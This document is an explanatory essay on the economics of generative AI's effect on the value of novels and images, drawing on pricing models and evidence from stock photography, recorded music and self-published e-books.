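# Does unlimited AI-generated work drive the value of novels and images to zero?

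## What does it mean to say that AI makes creative work worthless?

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, music or video in response to a written request. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022, and the chatbot ChatGPT followed late that year. Anyone with an internet connection can now produce a novel-length text or a finished illustration for little or no money. Some writers conclude that novels and pictures must therefore lose their value, because nobody will pay for one when everybody can have an endless supply.

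An early version of this claim appeared as a parable on the blog Coagulopath (2022). Villagers find a nearly limitless hoard of gold in a dead dragon's mountain, each believes they are rich, and soon nobody will accept gold as payment. The blogger expected art to lose its value in the same way, keeping only the value that comes from the circumstances in which it was made. In *Alchemy*, Josh Collinsworth (2025) also used gold, arguing that an alchemist who could turn lead into gold would have made gold cheap, much as modern extraction made salt cheap.

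In his September 2025 essay *What If All Media is Marketing?*, the media analyst Doug Shapiro argues that when a product becomes cheap to make, many newcomers enter the market with low-priced alternatives and buyers become more sensitive to price. The price then falls toward the cost of supplying one more copy, which for a digital file is almost nothing. Shapiro expects most content to stop earning a profit and to serve as advertising for whatever remains scarce, as recorded music already does for concerts.

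These writers disagree about whose work loses its value. Shapiro forecasts that everyone's will. Collinsworth thinks that AI output is worthless but that human art keeps its value because a person struggled to make it. That view is close to those of people who reject the general claim, such as Ben Thompson. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson expects plentiful AI art to make human art more desirable because a person made it. The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that cheap machine-made goods make people richer, and that richer people spend more on things whose appeal lies partly in the person behind them.

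Jon Murphy, an economist writing for Econlib in August 2025, expects the market to split. People will use AI for pictures they would never have paid for, such as a cartoon of a bowling team, while human artists will keep most of the work that clients value highly. His main reason was that software is bad at understanding what a client wants, but that was a judgment about the models of 2025, and it weakens as models improve. Thompson and Imas have a stronger argument, since it would hold even if AI painted as well as anyone, but it depends on buyers caring who made the work. Crooked Timber's *A note on the threat to art from AI* gives a reason to doubt that they do: people shopping for a rug at IKEA mostly want one that looks good and costs little, and most would take an AI-made imitation of a famous designer's work over the expensive original.

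The comparison with gold also makes the conclusion seem easier to reach than it is. One ounce of gold is as good as another, but a reader waiting for the next book in a series will not accept a random novel instead. Economists call works substitutes if buyers will accept one in place of another, and they call the degree to which buyers see works as different, and prefer some to others, differentiation. Their models of price depend largely on substitution and differentiation.

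### Five meanings of "value"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "value", which even careful writers use in more than one sense. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) wrote in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it* that abundance destroyed the price of freelance writing, but the figures they cite count job postings. Postings for the most routine writing, such as "About Us" pages, fell by half on one freelancing platform, but the figures don't show what the remaining jobs paid. Shapiro concedes that Netflix and Spotify have been raising their prices, and bases the case for falling prices on revenue per hour of use, which Shapiro estimates is about ten times as high for a CD as for Spotify.

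At least five different things can rise or fall when AI enters a market:

1. The price of a copy is what a buyer pays for one e-book or for the right to use one picture.
2. Revenue per work is what one title or image earns over a stated period, such as its first year.
3. Market revenue is what all buyers together spend on a kind of work.
4. Consumer surplus is the benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay. It starts from willingness to pay, the most that a buyer would give for a work. A reader who would have paid up to $12 for a novel and gets it for $5 has a surplus of $7.
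5. Worth that is not commercial covers everything else people mean when they call a book or a painting valuable, including what it meant to the person who made it.

The price of a copy and consumer surplus can easily move in opposite directions. If the reader who would pay $12 for a novel gets it free, the price is zero and the surplus is the full $12. Murphy's bowling cartoon also had a price of zero, and it still pleased somebody. A low price can therefore mean that nobody wants a work, or that people who want it very much no longer have to pay for it.

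Commercial figures cannot settle the last meaning. In the Coagulopath parable, the dragonslayer keeps one gold piece on the mantelpiece long after gold has lost its market value, because of what it took to win. Collinsworth similarly says that the human story is part of the work. Accepting this view, or dismissing it as sentimental, does not commit anyone to a prediction about whether novelists will make a living.

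The commercial meanings of "worthless" can differ widely in practice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small genre has 100 novels on sale, AI raises the number to 1,000, and every novel still costs $5. Readers have limited time, so they buy a few more books than before, but far fewer than ten times as many. With more to choose from, they find books that suit them slightly better.

| | Before | After |
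|---|---|---|
| Novels on sale | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price of a copy | $5 | $5 |
| Copies sold in a year | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Market revenue | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Average revenue per novel | $500 | $60 |
| Average willingness to pay for a copy bought | $8 | $8.50 |
| Consumer surplus | $30,000 | $42,000 |

In this example, the price has stayed the same, readers are better off and the market has grown by a fifth, but the average novel earns 88% less. This kind of fall is called dilution, and it happens because the number of works grows faster than spending. Earnings can also vary widely around the average. One favorite author might sell as many copies as ever while hundreds of the new titles sell none.

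Something similar seems to be happening in self-published genre fiction. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks 14,419 e-books released since January 2023. Total quarterly revenue in the sample rose steeply, although the rise is inflated because the sample excludes older books and so starts almost empty. But in six of eight genres, the average 2025 title that sold any copies earned less around its launch than the average such title from 2023. Readers appear to have gained a little. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that books containing AI text raised consumer surplus by about 7% in 2025.

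### The cost of a new work and the cost of another copy

The creation cost of a work is the cost of making it, and the marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more copy. In Coagulopath's example of a Metallica album, writing and recording the album is a creation cost, while pressing and shipping each disc is a marginal cost.

File sharing brought the marginal cost of music close to zero around 2000. E-books did the same for novels, and Amazon opened its Kindle store years before ChatGPT was released. So by 2022 copies already cost almost nothing to supply, and people still paid for them. The markup is the part of a price above marginal cost, and on an e-book it is nearly the whole price. It is also the money that can pay an author for the time spent writing.

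The simplest form of the claim therefore skips a step. Shapiro moves from falling creation costs to the rule that prices approach marginal cost, then notes that the marginal cost of media is essentially zero. But it was essentially zero before creation costs fell. If prices now fall, it is because cheaper creation brings in many rival works that buyers will accept as substitutes. Without those substitutes, cheaper creation raises producers' profits and leaves prices unchanged.

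AI has made the text of a novel vastly cheaper to produce. The novelist Nicorvo counted 4,500 hours of work over five years on one novel, which brought an advance of $40,000 before the agent's share. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, according to Orbit's *OpenAI API Pricing 2026* (2026). A 90,000-word novel is therefore about 120,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for that model, one of the strongest on the market, so generating the novel's text costs $4.80. OpenAI charges 50 cents per million for GPT-6 Luna, or six cents a novel.

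Those sums assume that the model writes the whole text in one go. A more realistic method is to write chapter by chapter and have the model reread the draft each time. With thirty chapters of equal length, and at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, rereading adds about $14 and brings the total to roughly $19. Ten complete drafts made this way would cost less than $200, though any reasoning the model does before writing would add to the bill. As for time, Reimers and Waldfogel cite a service for first-time authors that advertises a formatted book "in under 30 minutes". That is a seller's promise, and it leaves out any time a careful person would spend on planning and revision.

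Pictures are cheaper still. The image model in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list costs $30 per million tokens of image output, so a picture that takes 4,000 tokens costs 12 cents. Many users pay nothing. Murphy made the bowling cartoon in seconds with ChatGPT for free.

In the invented example, the average novel earns $60, which is a disaster for someone who spent years on the book but a $41 profit for someone who spent $19. A person who puts out ten such books a year takes in $600, more than the average novel earned before the flood. Revenue per work can therefore fall very low before producers like this have a reason to stop. Some real producers work on a larger scale. Coral Hart, the pen name of a romance writer, reportedly released 200 AI-written novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per title. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes another seller,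 Bill Johns, who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon, some of which have never sold a copy.

### How people buy novels and images

Where the loss shows up depends on how a market sells its works, and novels and images reach buyers in several quite different ways.

Most of the AI-written novels that researchers have studied are self-published e-books on Amazon, which has over two-thirds of the world's e-book sales. An author uploads a file through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing service and sets a price, and Amazon keeps a share of each sale. No editor decides what gets in, and listing a book costs next to nothing. Amazon does limit how many books can be listed, and Johns tries to produce ten new ones a week because that is the most it permits. Authors must tell Amazon if AI generated the content, but Reimers and Waldfogel point out that Amazon does not pass this on to shoppers. This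 matters for the argument from provenance because readers cannot easily pay extra for a human author without knowing which books have one.

Many of the same e-books are also in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets members borrow as many titles as they like. Members pay nothing extra to borrow another book, so a borrowed copy has no individual price. Amazon instead pays authors from a subscription pool, a fund of subscribers' money that it divides according to use. Adding a book to Kindle Unlimited doesn't change the monthly fee, but the new book competes with all the others for the same borrowers.

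Stock images work differently again. A stock library is a large collection of ready-made pictures, used mostly by businesses, bloggers and journalists who need, say, a photograph of someone filling up a car. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a platform where customers buy a monthly subscription for a set number of images. Every image carries the same price, and its author receives 33% of the net price. Because the platform fixes the price, a large supply of new pictures cannot lower it directly. But after the platform admitted AI images in December 2022, any given picture became less likely to sell at all, almost exactly as in the invented example.

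With a commission, the client pays a person to make something new, such as a portrait or a book cover. There are no further copies to sell, so the fee has to cover the cost of creating the work, and AI has cut that cost. A writer for The Ethics Centre needed a cover image and generated one with Stable Diffusion, noting that the alternative was to hire a photographer or buy from a stock library. Photographers can lose work this way without any change in their rates, so price records can miss the effect.

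Unique originals, such as a painting or a signed print from an edition of one, are at the other extreme. Buyers pay partly to own something no one else can, and an endless supply of similar pictures does not create a second copy of it. But exclusivity seems to add less value to works made with AI. In an experiment that Imas describes, people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to that of AI-generated ones. Imas attributes this to bidders feeling that an AI picture could always be made again, whatever the seller said about the number of copies.

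## When does cheap, unlimited supply drive prices to zero?

The rule that prices fall to marginal cost comes from markets where every seller offers the same thing. Suppose two websites sell the same e-book of *Pride and Prejudice*, and supplying a copy costs them nothing. If one charges $2, the other can charge $1.99 and take every customer. The first can win them back at $1.98, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches zero. This takes only two sellers, and adding more doesn't change the result.

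Economists call this Bertrand competition. It drives down the price of Jane Austen's novels because nobody has to pay for writing them again. If a second seller had to spend $10,000 to produce a novel identical to one already on sale, they would foresee the price war and stay out, and the first seller could keep charging a high price. So even with identical goods, the price collapses only if rivals have already paid for their versions or can make them for nothing, as they nearly can with AI.

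But two AI novels are still different novels, and a seller whose product differs from the rest can raise the price a little without losing everyone. How far it pays to go depends on how many customers leave. The most profitable price follows this rule:

markup = copies sold ÷ copies lost per extra dollar on the price

If a novel sells 1,000 copies and each extra dollar would drive away 250 buyers, the most profitable markup is $4. If the goods are identical, one extra cent would drive away every buyer, so the markup is zero.

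### Two markets with the same costs

Two standard models of taste lead to opposite conclusions about how cheaper creation affects this markup. In both examples, 100,000 readers each buy exactly one novel, and extra copies cost nothing to supply. Anyone can add a title by paying the creation cost, F, and people do so as long as a new title would earn more than F. AI then cuts F from $10,000 to $10.

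Salop (1979), in *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods*, arranged buyers around a circle, where each point represents a different taste. Novels are spaced evenly around it, and readers lose more enjoyment the farther they are from the nearest one. The taste parameter, t, sets the rate of that loss. Here t is $10 for the whole circle, so a reader whose nearest novel is a twentieth of the way round loses 50 cents' worth of enjoyment.

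If a seller adds a cent to the price, the readers who were almost undecided between that title and a neighboring one will switch. There are 100 of them, or 10,000 per extra dollar, however many titles are on sale. Each of n titles sells 100,000/n copies, so the markup rule gives a price of t/n. Revenue per title is that price times the copies sold, and setting it equal to F gives the number of titles at which entry stops:

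n = √(t × buyers / F)

If a title costs $10,000 to create, the market can support 10 titles, and each copy sells for $1. If the creation cost falls to $10, the market can support about 316 titles, and the price falls to about 3 cents.

The other model, called logit, has no circle. Each reader reacts separately to every title, and a reader's opinion of one is no guide to their opinion of the next. The reactions follow a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the Gumbel distribution, and 1/α measures their spread in dollars. If every reader has to buy something (economists say there is no outside option), the price is

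p = (1/α) / (1 − 1/n)

If 1/α is $4 and each title costs $10,000 to create, the model predicts 41 titles priced at $4.10 each. If the creation cost falls to $10, the number of titles rises to about 40,000, but the price only falls to $4.

| | Circle, F = $10,000 | Circle, F = $10 | Logit, F = $10,000 | Logit, F = $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 10 | 316 | 41 | 40,001 |
| Price of a copy | $1.00 | $0.03 | $4.10 | $4.00 |
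| Copies sold per title | 10,000 | 316 | 2,439 | 2.5 |
| Revenue per title | $10,000 | $10 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Market revenue | $100,000 | $3,162 | $410,000 | $400,010 |

Revenue per title falls a thousandfold in both markets because of free entry. If titles cost $10 to make and were earning $50, somebody would make another. The new title would take readers from those already on sale, and might push prices down too. Entry continues until a new title earns only what it cost to make. This argument doesn't depend on taste, so it applies to any market that anyone can enter cheaply. Revenue can settle below the cost of making a title (F) because some people write for pleasure. Reimers and Waldfogel count an author's other gratifications as a benefit alongside revenue in their theory of book creation.

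How a title loses its revenue depends on readers' tastes. In the circle model, price and copies per title both fall to about a thirtieth of their original levels. In the logit model, the price barely changes, but the average title's readership falls from 2,439 to two or three.

New titles on the circle fill the gaps between the old ones, so almost every reader has a good alternative close by. With 10 titles, a seller who raises the price by one cent loses 100 of 10,000 readers, or 1%. With 316 titles, the seller still loses 100 readers but has only 316, so nearly a third of them leave. In the logit market, the same one-cent rise drives away about a quarter of 1% of a title's readers, whether there are 41 titles or 40,000, because adding titles doesn't, on average, bring a reader's second choice any closer to the favorite.

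A price of 3 cents is bad for writers as a group but very good for readers. In the circle model, the average reader used to pay $1 and lose 25 cents' worth of enjoyment from an imperfect match. Afterwards, the price and the lost enjoyment together come to about 4 cents. Readers as a group gain about $121,000, more than the $97,000 the market lost in revenue. Sellers as a group make no less profit, since free entry had already brought their profits to zero and they save as much in creation costs as they lose in revenue.

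*Salop (1979)* (2016), a wiki page that works through the circle model, adds that free entry produces twice as many titles as would be best for buyers and sellers together. People who add a title count all its sales as a gain, although most of its readers would otherwise have bought something nearly as good. In the example, the resulting waste falls from $25,000 when a title costs $10,000 to produce to about $800 when it costs $10, so in this model the problem shrinks as lower costs bring in more titles.

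### The gap between first and second choice

Perloff and Salop (1984), in *Equilibrium with product differentiation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1985, found a general condition for the price to fall to marginal cost. In their model each reader attaches a value to every title, independently of the others, and buys the one that is worth most after subtracting its price. When all sellers charge the same, the price is

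p(n) = c + 1/M(n), where M(n) = n(n − 1) ∫ G(θ)ⁿ⁻² g(θ)² dθ

Here c is marginal cost, G(θ) is the share of readers who value a given title below θ, and g(θ) is the density of readers at that value. M(n) is the share of readers, per dollar, whose first and second choices are almost tied. A seller would lose these readers by charging more. If near-ties become common as the number of titles grows, the price falls to marginal cost.

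Cheap, unlimited supply always drives prices to zero if there is a maximum that any reader would pay for any title. With enough titles on sale, every reader values both their favorite and their second choice at close to that maximum. If there is no maximum, the price may stop falling. In Perloff and Salop's example, where tastes follow an exponential curve, the price is the same with two sellers as with a million.

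They thought the first case was the realistic one, since people have limited money and so can't value anything without limit. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a price of zero. They hedged it in a footnote, suggesting that with an infinite number of brands, each might be of unlimited value to at least one person.

But the argument is about the eventual price, which can take a very long time to reach. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) calculates how fast markups change for many different patterns of taste. It finds that when sellers are numerous, the markup is roughly proportional to the average gap between a buyer's first and second choices, which depends on how often people have extreme tastes. The table below sets the markup at $1 when there are 10 titles. The figures for uniform and normal tastes come from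 the paper, and the other two rows follow from its formulas.

| How tastes vary | 10 titles | 1,000 titles | 1,000,000 titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: a hard maximum, with many readers near it | $1.00 | $0.01 | $0.00001 |
| Normal: the familiar bell curve | $1.00 | $0.47 | $0.32 |
| Gumbel: the logit model | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Pareto with exponent 3: extreme tastes are fairly common | $1.00 | $4.50 | $45 |

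In the last row, the price rises as the number of competitors grows. With so many titles to choose from, each reader eventually finds one they like far more than any other, and its seller can charge for the difference. The row shows that more competition doesn't necessarily lower prices, though the $45 is not a forecast for e-books.

Gabaix and colleagues treat the normal curve as the natural benchmark, because it results when many small influences add up to a person's taste. Its result falls between those of the two earlier examples. Suppose tastes are normal with a standard deviation of $9, with the same 100,000 readers and the same creation costs. When a title costs $10,000 to make, there are about 41 titles, priced at $4.15 each. When the cost falls to $10, there are about 22,000, priced at $2.23. A thousandfold fall in creation cost therefore nearly halves the price but leaves it well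 above zero.

Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether markups keep falling as competitors multiply. Gabaix and colleagues cite research on mutual funds, where markups exceed 1% of the money invested in most asset classes, even with hundreds of competing funds. They also cite a study of small local markets, where markups dropped quickly as the number of competitors rose to three and then leveled off. But another study they cite found that bigger retail markets have bigger shops, which may mean that margins there are thinner. All of these markets had far fewer competitors than Amazon has titles.

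Perloff and Salop point out that a mistaken belief in one brand's superiority supports a price just as a real difference does, and suggest aspirin as an example. A reader who would never notice that AI wrote a novel might still pay extra for one with a human author's name on it.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to AI is that they assume each new title is an independent draw. A novel generated to be as close as possible to a particular bestseller is not. If the imitation is good enough, the bestseller's readers will have a first and second choice that are almost tied, however extreme their tastes are, and the price can fall as it did for the two copies of Austen. One very good imitation of a book might therefore lower its price more than a million unrelated AI novels would.

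### When some works are better than others

Some books are much better liked than others, and creators can't tell beforehand which will be. The analysis so far has left this out by assuming that every title has the same average appeal. When appeal varies in this way, free entry brings the expected revenue of a new work down to the cost of creating it, though individual works earn more or less than that.

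In the logit example, suppose the 41 original novels, which cost $10,000 each to write, are still on sale when AI titles that cost $10 each to make begin to appear. Suppose also that, at the same price, readers pick any one original 100 times as often as any one AI title. People keep adding AI titles until each earns only $10, which happens at about 35,900 titles. Each original then earns 100 times as much, or $1,000. If readers prefer the originals by 500 to 1, about 19,500 AI titles appear and each original earns $5,000. At about 1,000 to 1, an AI title can't earn back even its $10, so none appear and the originals go on earning $10,000 each.

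A good book therefore still earns well above what an AI title costs to create, but it has to be enormously more popular than an AI title to earn what it did before. Bestsellers outsell obscure books by more than 1,000 to 1, so a few authors can still be rich in a market where most titles barely sell. The writers most at risk are those whose books are only 20 or 50 times as popular as an AI title. Their existing books will still sell a little, but nobody has a financial reason to spend $10,000 on writing the next one.

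Readers care less about the average new book than about the best ones they can find, and a larger number of books helps them find better ones. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with two imaginary sets of books. The first has 200,000 titles, and their quality, by which the economists mean whatever makes people want a book, follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a million titles and the same spread, but a mean of −0.5, so it is worse at every percentile. For example, a book at the 95th percentile scores 1.64 in the first set and 1.14 in the second.

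Counting down from the top, though, the 10,000th-best book scores 1.64 in the small set and 1.83 in the large one, because five times as many attempts have produced more good books as well as more bad ones. The large set pulls ahead only after about the first 740 books. Reimers and Waldfogel use the 200th-best book as their example of an improvement, but on their figures the large set is slightly behind at that rank, with 3.04 against 3.09. With a normal curve, extra attempts raise scores less and less toward the top, and a lower average can easily cancel the gain. So a large increase in mediocre writing could give readers many more decent books without making the best ones any better.

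### What readers gain from a larger, worse selection

The logit model also has a formula for consumer surplus. For each reader, surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where δ is the average appeal of a title after subtracting its price, and the sum runs over every title on sale. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing, which has an appeal of zero. Multiplying the result by 1/α converts it into dollars.

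With 10 novels that each have a δ of 0, the formula gives ln(11), or about 2.40. With 100 worse novels in their place, each with a δ of −1, it gives about 3.63. If 1/α is $4, the average reader is better off by $4.94, even though every new book is less appealing than the ones it replaced. Readers' tastes differ, so each reader is more likely to find a book that suits them among 100 than among 10.

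If the new books join the old ones instead of replacing them, surplus can't fall in this model, because the sum only grows. The gain may be tiny, though. Adding 1,000 dreadful books with a δ of −10 to the original 10 raises surplus by less than two cents per reader.

These formulas tend to exaggerate the benefits of variety because they assume each new title has a fresh chance of delighting somebody. In the earlier logit market, increasing the number of titles from 41 to 40,001 makes the average reader about $27.60 better off, nearly seven times the price of a book, which few people would believe of a real bookshop. Gabaix and colleagues discuss this common criticism and reply that the gains are much smaller when extreme tastes are rarer. They calculate that if preferences for toothpaste follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of $1, even a million producers would give buyers a surplus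 of no more than $5.25 a tube.

How alike the books are matters as well. Reimers and Waldfogel use an extended version of the model, called nested logit, with a parameter σ that runs from 0 to 1. At 0 it is the plain logit model, and as it approaches 1 the books become interchangeable. Surplus is then proportional to

ln[1 + (Σe^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

At their main value of σ, 0.443, swapping the 10 novels for the 100 worse ones still helps readers, but the result rises only from 1.53 to 1.75. At 0.75, the highest value they try, the books are so alike that the swap hurts readers, and the result falls from 1.02 to 0.77. They estimate that the AI books actually on sale, which were added to the human ones, produced the 7% gain for 2025 mentioned earlier.

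### Search, clutter and reading time

This assumes that readers know every title and can compare them effortlessly, which they can't with 40,000 novels on sale. Perloff and Salop show that if each buyer knows only k of the titles, the price is the one that k sellers would charge, however many others exist. The worst case for sellers is uniform tastes, where readers' values are spread evenly over a range, say $10. The price would then be a thousandth of a cent if readers compared a million titles, but $2 if each reader knew of only five. Prices can therefore stay well above zero despite unlimited supply if readers know of only a few titles. A recommendation system that searched the whole catalog well for each reader would weaken this protection.

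Adding low-quality pictures can also drive buyers away. Goldberg and Lam model a picture library with a fixed price, where a buyer spends effort searching, looks at one picture at random, and buys it if it is good enough. People search more when the average picture is better and when the collection is larger. If AI pictures are worse on average, adding them makes the collection larger but each search less likely to succeed, so whether people search more or less depends on how much they value variety.

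Suppose a look at a human-made picture leads to a sale 25% of the time, as in the model's simulations, and a look at an AI picture does so half as often. Suppose also that human artists fill 40% of the places in the library before AI arrives, and that afterward they fill 30% and AI pictures fill 50%. The share of searches that end in a sale then falls from 25% to 17%. If buyers care little about variety (a weight of 0.1 in the model), the share who search falls from 29% to 25%, and the share who buy falls from 7.3% to 4.3%. If they care a lot (a weight of 1), nearly everyone searches, and sales rise slightly despite the failed searches. Total sales grew on the real platform that Goldberg and Lam studied. The model also assumes that buyers search at random, which makes clutter look worse than it would be on a site that ranks its results well.

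*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) goes further and treats AI content as pollution that makes it harder for everyone to find what they want. If the pollution is bad enough, cheaper AI production lowers prices but still leaves society worse off. This could happen, and the logit formula misses it because in that formula a book nobody wants can't hurt anyone. But the result comes close to restating the assumption that clutter does serious harm. Researchers would have to measure how much harm it actually does, and good filters reduce that harm.

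Reading time also limits the market. Both main examples keep sales at 100,000 copies, however many titles there are and however little they cost. That is a simplification, but a reasonable one for novels. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word book takes six hours to read. For a reader who values their time at $5 an hour, a $4 novel costs $34 including time, and making it free cuts that by only 12%. Because a novel takes hours to read, people also have a reason to be choosy. A reader who would enjoy one novel more than another by 50 cents an hour should be willing to pay $3 extra for it, even if the other is free.

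The examples also assume that everyone buys, but a real reader can ask a chatbot for a story instead. In the logit model, this reduces sales without reducing the price. If half the readers left to generate their own novels, the remaining titles would still cost about $4, but market revenue and the number of titles that could cover their costs would both fall by half. In the circle model, sellers couldn't charge anything if a free generator could match any taste.

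Looking at a picture takes seconds, so time is less of a limit for images. The number of uses matters more. A magazine needs one cover per issue, and free pictures don't lead it to publish more issues. People do find extra uses for free pictures, like Murphy's bowling cartoon, but those uses bring in no revenue.

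## Was there already more than anyone could read or look at before AI?

If a huge supply of substitutes were enough to make new novels worthless, new novels should have lost their value long before 2022. Gwern's *Culture Is Not About Esthetics*, written many years before ChatGPT, cites a Google estimate of more than 130 million books. Someone who reads one a week for 60 years will finish about 3,100, or one in 42,000. Gwern puts a lifetime at 500,000 hours. Someone who spent every hour reading novels, at six hours each, would finish about 83,000, less than 0.1% of the total.

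Most of those books would bore any given reader, so Gwern repeats the exercise with good ones from a single genre. The winners of science fiction's two most prestigious awards, the Hugo and the Nebula, come to about 100 novels, or two years of reading. Adding their sequels and the main runners-up makes it at least eight years, long enough that Gwern would not have noticed if the science fiction industry had collapsed on the day Gwern started the list.

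The essay uses this to argue that society should discourage people from writing more fiction. Its first premise is that making something is wasteful if an existing thing fills the same need equally well, and its second is that old books would satisfy the readers of new ones equally well. Gwern warns readers not to take the argument too seriously, and the second premise is hard to reconcile with what people buy. Many old novels are free because their copyright has expired, so nobody could charge for a new one if readers thought the old ones were just as good.

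### Why people still buy new books

Gwern considers several reasons people might choose newer works over older ones. People may want to read a book before someone spoils the ending, but only a few famous works a year are at risk of that. Old-fashioned language puts readers off Chaucer, but it can't explain why books from the 2000s outsell those from the 1990s. Gwern suspects that much of the preference comes from marketing and from new titles replacing old ones in shops and catalogs.

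A reader once asked the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Gwern quotes, what would happen if a law banned new art, and work from 30 or 50 years ago was released again in its place. Cowen thought people would adapt, and that some of the old books would become bestsellers because people like to share cultural experiences. That desire to share seems to me the best explanation of why people buy new books now, when old ones can be just as good. A novel that your friends are reading this month gives you something to talk about, and readers of an unfinished series can argue about how it will end. New books also have characters who live roughly as their readers do.

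The backlog therefore shows that a large number of works doesn't by itself bring the price to zero. It is weaker evidence that AI is harmless because, unlike the backlog, AI novels can be as current as new human ones. They can include the latest technology and imitate last month's bestseller. A shared audience would be harder to create with AI, since people who each read a different generated novel have little to discuss.

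### Stock photographs for a dollar

Earlier technologies that made creative work cheaper offer a more direct test. In a 2006 article for Wired, Jeff Howe described how the photographer Mark Harmel offered pictures to a museum for $100 to $150 each, about half the usual corporate rate. The museum instead chose iStockphoto, a website where amateurs sold pictures for about $1. Harmel had earned $69,000 from 100 stock pictures in 2000 but earned $59,000 from more than 1,000 in 2005, so his average earnings per picture fell from $690 to less than $60.

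The price fell by about 99% for buyers who switched, but it did not then fall to zero, even though amateurs kept uploading. Shutterstock, a rival library that sells subscriptions, took in about $170 million in 2012 with some 23 million images, and about $650 million in 2019 with more than 300 million. Its revenue nearly quadrupled, while revenue per image on offer fell from about $7 to about $2. These revenue figures include video and music, so images alone probably did worse. Some of the growth also came at the expense of older agencies, so the whole market grew more slowly than Shutterstock.

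### Recorded music since 1999

File sharing was a harder test for music because it gave listeners free copies of the exact songs they wanted. US recorded-music revenue fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to below $7 billion by the mid-2010s.

Streaming then reversed the decline. Fortune (2017) reported that streaming had grown from 9% to 51% of US music revenue in five years and brought in $3.9 billion, which implies a total of about $7.6 billion. By 2024 the total was $17.7 billion, a record in nominal dollars but still about a third below the 1999 figure after adjusting for inflation.

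The industry's trade body, the RIAA, has since switched from retail to wholesale prices, so its later totals look smaller. Its *Year End Revenue 2025* (2026) gives $11.5 billion for 2025. On the new basis, revenue grew 3.1% that year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026). It rose a further 6.9% in the first half of 2026, when streaming made up 82% of the total, according to the RIAA's *6.9% Growth Outpaces US Inflation as Streaming, Physical and Sync Revenues Rise* (2026).

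The price of one more song fell to zero and has stayed there. A subscriber pays nothing extra to play a song, just as a pirate paid nothing to download it. But 106.5 million paid accounts now bring in $6.4 billion a year at wholesale, or about $60 per account. Sellers recovered by charging for access to the whole catalog. The recovery took about 15 years, a large part of a musician's career.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, report that the number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. US music revenue fell by roughly 40% over those years, so revenue per new release fell by about 80%. This figure is crude because some of the money went to older recordings. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, a study of music released from 1980 to 2010, cites evidence that the quality of new music held up even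 as revenue fell.

### Self-published e-books

The number of new books also rose sharply once Amazon let authors upload e-books without a publisher. Publishing analysts at Bowker estimated that 6.8 million ISBNs, the identifying numbers for books, were assigned between 2002 and 2009, or about 850,000 a year. Reimers and Waldfogel report that Bowker counted 2.74 million in 2023. AI probably explains little of that increase. The count fell to 2.37 million in 2024 even as large numbers of AI books appeared on Amazon, because many self-published authors don't get an ISBN.

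Many self-published novels cost 99 cents, but Amazon's royalties gave authors a reason to charge at least $2.99. Since 2010, Amazon has paid authors 70% of the price of an e-book that costs between $2.99 and $9.99, and 35% outside that range. An author who cuts the price from $2.99 to 99 cents gets about 35 cents a copy instead of about $2.09, and has to sell about six times as many copies to earn the same amount.

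US publishers' revenue stayed between about $25 billion and $30 billion a year from 2010 to 2022, according to the Association of American Publishers. After inflation that is a decline, but far smaller than the fall in music revenue. The figures leave out most self-publishing, and a single book can have several ISBNs, so nobody can calculate revenue per title exactly. Still, if new titles tripled while spending barely grew, the average new title must have earned far less. Some did very well, and Reimers and Waldfogel point out that many self-published books became bestsellers.

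### Why extra works help buyers when hits are unpredictable

Those bestsellers are why buyers can gain a lot when releasing new work becomes cheaper. Suppose nine bands each record a song, but a label can afford to release only three. If the label knew which songs people would like, it would release the best three, and cheaper distribution would only add six worse songs. But if it chose blindly, the six rejected songs would on average include two of the best three, and cheaper distribution would make those available too.

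Aguiar and Waldfogel express this with a rule. A label guesses a song's revenue as y′ = y + ν, where y is what the song would earn and ν is the label's error. It releases the song if y′ is greater than the cost, T. When T falls, the label also releases songs with lower guesses. If ν is always zero, these added songs earn less than the ones it would have released anyway, but if the errors are large, some of the added songs become hits.

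To measure the difference, the two economists estimated demand from track sales in 17 countries in 2011. They then modeled tripling the number of songs in the US, assuming either that labels had chosen the original third with perfect foresight or that they had relied on realistic forecasts. The extra songs added nearly 20 times as much consumer surplus when labels had relied on realistic forecasts.

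The factor of 20 depends on how badly labels predict which songs will sell. Nobody knows that precisely, but there is good evidence that they predict badly. As releases multiplied, independent labels and new artists took a growing share of bestselling music, so listeners were finding songs that the big labels would probably have passed over.

### What AI changes

All these technologies mainly made work cheaper to copy and distribute. Digital cameras and home recording also made some work cheaper to create, but a person still had to take the photograph or write the song. The number of people willing to do that, and the time they had, limited the supply of new work. AI loosens that limit, so one romance writer can release 200 novels in a year.

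AI may also change what kind of work gets added. The bands that uploaded their own songs in 2008 brought their own ideas, some of them very good. Reimers and Waldfogel warn that if AI books have low average quality and vary little, none will be exceptional, and readers will gain little from the unpredictability that made extra music so valuable.

### Could abundance wear out the audience?

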